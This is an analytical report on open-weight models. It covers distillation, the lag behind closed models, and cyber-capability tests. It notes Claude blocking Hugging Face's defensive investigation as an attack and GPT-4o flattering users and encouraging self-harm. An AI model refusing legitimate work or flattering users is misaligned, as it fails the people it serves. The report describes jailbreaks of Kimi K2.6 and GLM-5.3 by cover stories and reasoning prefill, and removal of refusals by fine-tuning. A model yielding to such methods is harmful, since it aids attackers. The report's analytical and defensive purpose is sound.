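A small amount of training data can considerably improve a narrow skill. In a controlled experiment, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* found that fewer than 920 examples notably improved a model's reasoning, and by more than reinforcement learning alone did. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

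However, small student models perform much worse than the model they were distilled from. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch also warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse on everything else.

The Chinese labs have used distillation on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the fine-tuning data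 for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, contained 20 billion.

By September, Anthropic was reporting over 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months. A message may not be the same unit as an exchange, but the volume has clearly grown a lot. Anthropic has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this, and outsiders cannot check its account records. But there is independent evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

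### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

Researchers put Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to Hindustan Times. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation the gap could almost double. Just Security similarly argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. ByteDance's experience offers some support for this view. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other firms' models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind.

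Lambert thinks people overstate the importance of distillation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes K3 to good work on data, algorithms and training environments, and concludes that distillation from American models contributed little, if anything. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that distillation is not the main driver. It argues that a teacher model's outputs are a very good way to begin training a model to reason, but cannot fully develop that ability.

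Much of the disagreement is about reinforcement learning. American companies now use more than half their computing power for it and related techniques, up from about a twentieth in early 2024. A lab that trains its model to imitate the results can skip some of that computing. But in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, which another company's model cannot supply, and generating them takes up most of the computing. Copying therefore saves less computing on capabilities that depend more on reinforcement learning.

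The evidence best fits Epoch's position, which is between the two. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a lab needs several-fold for general abilities, and by more for narrow ones, but does not make up for a tenfold shortage. It calls its evidence patchy because the savings vary wildly from one test to another.

The dispute has limited bearing on the danger threshold. If Khan is right, stopping all distillation would lengthen a lag of three to six months to something under a year. That would be a valuable delay, but it wouldn't prevent open models from reaching the threshold. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback, worst for independent labs, which lack the data that large technology companies collect. Anthropic says it has recently cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, so the next year of Chinese releases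 should show who is right.

### From a lag to a date

If the lag is fairly stable, one can estimate when open models will reach a capability that a closed model already has:

**expected open crossing date = closed crossing date + lag**

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted over its hacking ability, dates from April 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put open models' lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. If that lag holds, an open model with similar hacking ability should appear between August and November 2026.

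The prediction depends considerably on which lag is used. The table applies the general estimates to any capability that first appeared in a closed model in April 2026.

| Estimate | Lag | Expected in open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | June 2026 |
| Hugging Face, via 凤凰网 | 2 to 5 months | June to September 2026 |
| Epoch AI, generous rule | 4 months | August 2026 |
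| Mozilla | 4.4 months | August or September 2026 |
| Epoch AI, strict rule | 6 months | October 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

All of these lags are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago closed models were at open models' current level from how long open models will need to reach today's closed frontier. Only the first can be measured. A gap also enters the data only once an open model has closed it, so a skill that no open model has matched does not raise the average, however long ago closed models acquired it. Anyone who uses the formula therefore assumes that the next gap will resemble those that have already closed.

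The formula's date also applies only to people who have the hardware to run the largest models. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below it. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. An amateur working at home might have to wait for those smaller models, which a criminal group could avoid by renting servers.

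### How a steady lag can hide a widening gap

A lag of four months does not always represent the same difference in ability. When models improve quickly, a lot happens in four months. With METR's time horizons, one can calculate the difference:

**task-length ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)**

The ratio is the longest task a closed model can usually manage divided by the longest an open model can usually manage at the same time. In Mozilla's fit, closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the ratio is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74. If the closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the open one can handle a task of about 7 hours.

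METR's own latest estimate of the doubling time is shorter. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The same 4.4-month lag is now 1.22 doublings, and the ratio is about 2.3. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, so an open model 4.4 months behind would manage just under 12. The lag in months has not changed, but the difference has gone from 5 hours to more than 15. (METR used different tasks for the two sets of results, so the hours are only roughly comparable.)

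Mozilla's fit also shows open models improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months compared with 5.5. If those rates held, open models would catch up about eleven months after the September report. But if METR's current estimate of 3.6 months for closed models is right, closed models are improving slightly faster than open ones and the gap is growing.

Ordinary benchmarks show similar gaps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

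A widening gap between open and closed models does not delay the point at which open models become dangerous. If the threshold is the ability to carry out a 10-hour attack unaided, an open model crosses it when it can do 10 hours of work, even if closed models can do 100 by then. The gap matters more for defence. A hospital or power company that has access to the best closed models, and uses them, could have a tool that handles jobs more than twice as long as any model an attacker can download.

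### What could break the pattern

Benchmarks may understate how far open models trail closed ones in real use. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is even larger on practical work than on private tests, because closed developers have more paying customers and learn from what those customers do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later and that it rivalled the top American models on key benchmarks. That does not prove Amodei wrong, because a model can match its competitors on general tests and still be much worse at breaking into a well-defended network.

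Open models may also not match a single large advance within the average lag, because that average comes from many small steps, some harder to copy than others. Reasoning models spread within months because the idea was simple once people knew it worked. If an advance came from a training run ten times larger than before, competitors would have to get the chips first. A developer can also choose not to copy a skill. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot trained without cybersecurity data, may be well behind in hacking even though it is close in general ability.

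The lags in the table also start from models that the public knew about. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch can only rank models with enough public test results. Suppose a company builds a dangerous model in January and announces it in April, and an open equivalent appears in September. The true lag is eight months, but everyone outside the company has five months to prepare. Keeping the strongest models private might still slow competitors down, because they can't distil a model they can't access.

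The lag could grow if American companies pull further ahead in computing power. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may already be widening. AI systems that speed up AI research would add to the advantage of whoever has the best ones. In April, Epoch thought the lag was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American data centres were expanding quickly and Chinese labs were struggling to get chips. But Moonshot has since released K3 and K3.1 Pro, which were both under 100 days behind when their weights came out, so planning around a lag of a year would be a considerable risk.

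## What changes once the weights are public

An open model that matches a closed one on every test is still easier to misuse. Most of a closed model's safeguards run on the developer's servers, outside the model, so they are not released with the weights. The rest are built into the weights, and anyone with a copy can try to remove them. The danger a release adds therefore depends partly on how well the built-in safeguards resist removal and partly on how many people can afford to run the model.

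### Which safeguards survive

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) argues that none of the usual safeguards gives reliable assurance for an open model. The table shows how releasing the weights affects each one.

| Safeguard | On a closed service | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | They come with the weights, but users can train them away |
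| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | The developer can supply them, but users can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for patterns of misuse | The developer cannot see what people do on their own computers |
| Account bans | The developer checks who its customers are and cuts off abusers | Nobody needs an account |
| Withdrawal | The developer corrects or retires the model | Existing copies keep working |

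A company that hosts an open model for paying customers can add its own filters and bans, but these affect only people who choose that host.

Refusals can fail even if nobody touches the weights. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, working only through the model's instructions and prompts, and got it to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Whether the recipes would have worked is another matter. Mindgard told Moonshot and had no reply. (The section on biological weapons gives refusal results for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.)

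### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest part of training. It learns to refuse much later, from far fewer examples. This later training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can train the model further to stop refusing. This takes little effort because the model does not have to learn chemistry, for example, only to answer questions about it.

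Researchers measure the effort needed to undo safety training in steps, each one an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps are enough to undo the best ordinary safety training. Some methods are designed to resist this, and their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attack them, the best last several hundred steps. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

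Users can also remove safeguards by accident. One defence, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. When researchers took models with this defence and trained them further on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons, the defence soon stopped working.

Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the usual name for a version that no longer refuses requests. Many of these are probably small models or near-duplicates. Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone within months of its release.

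Defenders sometimes need open-weight models too. Hugging Face tried to use Claude to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, but Claude's safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead.

### Filtering the training data

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The team trained one model on all the text and removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons before training the others.

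A simple program searched each document for specialist terms and passed any with fewer than two, which cleared over 90% of the collection. The strict version of the filter removed the rest, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones, which nearly halved the amount removed there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

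The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about weapons-related biology, they did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. The team then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

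That is a large improvement on a very low starting point. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, Hyperstack's price for the slightly older H100, this would cost about $70. A model as large as Kimi K3 uses 15 times as many parameters for each token, so the same attack might cost $1,000 or more and would need a much bigger cluster. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and suggest that good training material may be a greater obstacle than computing power. The fairly harmless dataset and tests they used cost their creators over $200,000, but nobody knows how good an attacker's material would have to be.

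A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it, and the filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A person who has the right paper can look up a single fact without a model's help, but a model that can read and combine fifty papers would still save an amateur a lot of work. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has tested how much a lack of specialist knowledge hurts a model's performance on complex tasks when it can search the web. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the supplied passages, but none of the defences worked when the team both supplied the passages and fine-tuned the models.

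The team tested only small models, using multiple-choice questions, so the results might not carry over to the largest open models. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models and took orders of magnitude more computing to undo than other safeguards. The largest model in those studies had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is over 500 times that size. Filtering also has to be done well. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI's team found one attempt at filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why.

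Developers may hesitate to filter this material out of training data because it is also useful to vaccine researchers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could later train the filtered model on it fairly efficiently for approved uses, but that doing so would still be quite expensive for an outsider.

### Unlearning and tamper resistance

Unlearning means adjusting a finished model so that it loses a particular body of knowledge. It is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data, but a small amount of fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back.

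*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) argues that unlearning can suppress a model's answers while leaving open the internal routes through which further training would change them. A model might therefore fail a test on dangerous biology at release and pass after very little training, so a low score at release is weak evidence of how quickly an attacker could raise it. The paper proposes finding and weakening those routes before release.

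In many versions of tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for withstanding them. Methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so it is hard to persuade a company competing on benchmark scores to use them. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge these criticisms but think it is far too early to give up on either method.

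Protection seems to last longer when it starts earlier. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical writing. To bring a model with 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

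### Removable modules

Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tried to store dangerous knowledge in parts of a model that the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GRAM. Each layer of the model gets a small extra module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. General text trains the shared weights as usual. When the model trains on virology papers, all of them update the virology module, but only some update the shared weights. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module.

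Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that a single training run with four modules produces 16 possible versions of the model. A company could publish the weights without the virology module and host the full version for vetted laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that Anthropic considers such methods possibly promising for open-weight models.

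In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. GRAM was better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the training data, which is closer to real conditions because nobody can sort trillions of tokens perfectly. After they deleted the modules, the model could predict sensitive text about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering.

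However, the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens to train on, while O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data would recover some of the knowledge. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a proxy for how well the models could help with a task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

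### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

Filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text. A model cannot easily infer the details of a laboratory method that was absent from that text, and it can write software or summarise contracts well without them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for biology when other researchers had disappointing results with toxic language, which a model can produce without any specific knowledge.

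Hacking depends heavily on general skill. Someone looking for a security flaw reads a program, works out what it will do with unexpected input, and tests the idea, much as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug. Removing that ability would ruin the model for customers who use it to write code. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), Nathan Lambert guesses that a model could learn most of Mythos's cybersecurity skills by becoming superhuman at coding, for which there is plenty of public data. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss also suggests that hacking depends on general skill, since the model was held back mostly by weaknesses in areas such as managing its time and using tools, which developers are trying to improve for everyone.

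GRAM included a cybersecurity module trained on research papers, but its shared weights were trained on a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the text of security papers. The deletion may have done little to the model's ability to find flaws in programs, which the experiment did not test. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive hacking as an open question.

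Developers can still leave material specifically about attacks out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. (A later section covers such decisions by Chinese companies.) The omission probably makes a model less familiar with particular tools and techniques, but a good coding agent with web access could look up many of them.

### What it costs to run a very large model

The memory a model needs is roughly:

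**memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter**

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up the 1.4 terabytes mentioned earlier. According to the cloud company Runpod, Kimi K3's published files come to 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stored only the experts at 4 bits and kept other parts of the model at 16. The computer also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

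Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which is enough to run Kimi K3. Eight of the older B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short, and *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a popular free program for running models, gives 16 as the minimum. Few people own hardware like this, but anyone with the money can rent it. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for eight B300s, or about $1,700 a day, and estimates that setting up the model takes an hour. Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 H100s for $64 an hour.

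A machine of this kind could not support a large business, but an attacker has no customers to serve. Runpod's set-up handles 16 requests at once and about an eighth of the longest text K3 can accept, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving customers. A month of private use at $50,000 would be a modest expense for a criminal group that expects to extort millions of dollars, but a serious one for a lone amateur.

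Using a copy that somebody else runs is far cheaper than running one's own. Thunder Compute's guide, *Kimi K3*, lists prices of $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. A job in which K3 read 2 million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $9.

### Lambert's argument about computing power and tools

Lambert thinks people who worry about open weights often forget how much else an attacker needs. He divides a capability like Mythos's into the weights, the software that gives the model tools it knows how to use, and the computing power to run it. Anyone could download the weights. He guesses that a model of Mythos's class might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 H100s, at around $10,000 a day. On this view, publishing such a model would strengthen the best attackers, but it "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet."

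He is right that downloads overstate the number of people who could do serious damage. But his figures already look high. At Hyperstack's price, 100 H100s cost $4,800 a day to rent. Software is also less of a barrier to running an open model than it was. vLLM could run K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, and it also handles the model's tool use. The methods Anthropic built around Mythos may be much harder to reproduce, and Lambert says he does not know what they are.

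The price per token for a given level of performance keeps falling, and Epoch AI found that it dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Estimates of the annual rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis that found a fall of between 10 and 1,000 times a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on a harder one. The hardest tasks may therefore stay expensive for longer than the largest estimates suggest.

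Smaller models also catch up with larger ones, as developers distil the large models and find better training data and methods. Epoch AI estimates that models able to run on a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 catch up in 6 to 12 months. If that held for hacking, an ability that first appeared in April 2026 would reach home computers between October 2026 and April 2027. It may well take longer, because small models tend to do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

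The most immediate reply to Lambert is that people can use hosted copies without any hardware of their own. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. But hosts can see what their customers send, so they can notice misuse if they look for it, and they can refuse to serve a customer. Runpod's shared version of K3 also does not allow fine-tuning, so a customer who wants to remove the model's refusals has to rent a whole machine or find a host that offers an altered version.

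Lambert is not certain that open release will stay acceptable. He thinks cybersecurity may be a "red line", and calls the danger to computer systems far more tangible than earlier fears about GPT-4 and biology. His argument is strongest for the first months after a release, when probably few people can privately run and modify the largest models. That number grows as prices fall.

### What irreversibility means in practice

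In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main model for ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this for people running their own copies of gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

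If a developer discovers that an open model is dangerous, it can delete the files from its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same. This makes the model harder to find, particularly for casual users, but it doesn't remove copies on private computers, and anyone who has one can upload it again under another name. The developer may not know where the copies are. Researchers are working on watermarks and on methods for tracing which models were derived from which, but these only help to identify a copy.

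The developer can also publish a corrected version. This often works reasonably well for ordinary software because the people at risk are the ones who install the update. With an open model, the people at risk may be a hospital's patients, while the person who would have to install the update is planning to attack the hospital. Honest users who have built products on the old version may not update either. Versions that others have fine-tuned or merged keep the original flaw until somebody rebuilds them.

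The danger from an old model can still fall if software companies fix the flaws it can find. Permanence is also part of the appeal of open models. A business that downloads one does not have to worry that the developer will retire it or cut off access, and researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later.

A developer could release a model without giving up all control, but no method for doing so is ready for the largest models. One option is to publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on the developer's servers, so that nobody could run the full model without permission. Passing data back and forth for every token would make the model slow, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. Another option is to encrypt the model so that it works only on requests the developer has approved. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters,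 but Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

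## Cyberattacks: the evidence on open models

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights the company published in late August 2026, builds working attacks on software about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April. Open models are still much weaker than the best closed ones at attacking a whole network unaided. But attackers don't need a model that can work alone. In October, hackers linked to China used a DeepSeek model against more than 200 organisations, with a person choosing the targets and stepping in when needed.

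### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, such as a mistake that lets an unusual web page overwrite part of a computer's memory. An exploit is what an attacker writes to take advantage of it. Attackers often need more than one exploit, because programs like web browsers have several layers of protection and the attacker has to get through each of them.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in real software, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and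 estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend.

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos on two cyber ranges, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". In May, a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI counts the improvements in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest it has seen since it began testing.

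Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. (A later section covers the US government's order on Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.)

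Some security researchers were less impressed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests with its own AI tools. This is a reasonable objection to the claims about finding bugs, but a weaker one to the claims about building exploits, which were one of Anthropic's main reasons for caution.

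### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

The four-to-seven-month lag mentioned earlier comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with closed models released some months earlier.

The first part of the study used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would typically need:

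| Level | Experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

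In the second part, the models attacked The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attacker begins with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so its result was level with that of Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier when it was new.

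AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. AISI treats the results from the ranges as weaker evidence than those from the 70 tasks because it has only a few ranges. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacked a particular hacking skill or could not keep a long job on track.

The study could understate or overstate the danger from open models. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But its test ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well there could fail on a well-defended network. AISI also warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

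The open models were also much cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. On narrow tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, though it ran the open models through other providers.

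V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but this hardly hindered the testers, who just asked again. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Kimi K3

Five weeks after GLM-5.2's release, Kimi K3 had overtaken it. AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and published preliminary results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

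One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model tries to get as far as it can with each flaw. It might first crash the program, then read and change memory it should not be able to reach, then take control of what the program does next. The last stage is to run any code the attacker likes. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models reached it on an average of 20.

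On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the range once in ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had finished it in earlier tests, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Many schools, clinics and small businesses probably have networks like that.

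K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. For the closed models, the testers had to switch off the separate filters that ordinary customers face. The comparison therefore shows what the models can do, but understates how much easier K3 is to misuse.

### GLM-5.3 and the Mythos level

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios covered the delay in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai published the weights that month, though Willison's notes, cited earlier, record no release. Anthropic's researchers later altered a copy of the model, which required the weights.

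Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, explains that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and its scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. This should worry anyone who relies on tests of a model as released. CAISI was right that GLM-5.2 was well behind the closed frontier, but the weights people could download in June were already a good enough starting point for a much more dangerous model, and Z.ai built one in about two months. A government might be able to do the same, though a criminal gang would struggle to.

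Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against its own Mythos Preview on the software flaws collected in ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The difference of six runs could easily be luck. In a separate internal test, which required taking full control of what a program does next, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, Mythos Preview 6%, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0%.

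GLM-5.3 usually refuses openly malicious requests. Anthropic got around these refusals 64% of the time with a deceptive cover story and 92% of the time by writing the beginning of the model's reasoning. After researchers altered the weights to remove refusals, the model declined only 6% of harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues write that the simpler methods did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

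Anthropic sells closed models and campaigns for regulation, so it has reasons to emphasise the danger of a free competitor. CAISI, which sells no models, broadly agreed in its September assessment. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, about four months before GLM-5.3 was announced.

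The table compares Mythos Preview with open models on four measures. Different organisations ran the two CyberGym tests, so that comparison is less reliable than the next two, which both come from Anthropic.

| Measure | Open model | Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | 83.1% | eWeek; *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* |
| Complete exploits for V8 | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 runs | 56 of 410 runs | Tom's Hardware |
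| Full control of a program's next actions | GLM-5.3: 4% | 6% | Tom's Hardware |
| The Last Ones, completed | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts (newer version) | CAISI; Shah |

An open model therefore reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview at building exploits, near the start of the August to November window implied by AISI's figure for the lag. The evidence does not show an open model matching Mythos Preview at attacking a whole network.

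By August, however, Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model. In Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's later Mythos 5 on CyberGym but far lower on ExploitBench (54.4% to 78.0%). As explained earlier, a closed model's lead matters more for defence than for whether an open model is dangerous.

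GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than Kimi K3. If it has 753 billion parameters, like GLM-5.2, it takes up roughly 380 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and should fit on a server with eight H100 chips. Renting that server would cost about $16 an hour at the Hyperstack price used earlier.

### Later tests of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

In October the security research company Irregular published results from 13 simulated attacks, each with many interdependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the tasks. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in August Kimi K3 had become the first open model to complete even one scenario. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out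 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve. Both closed models are newer than Mythos Preview, so the results are better evidence of how far GLM-5.3 is from today's frontier than of whether it reached the Mythos level.

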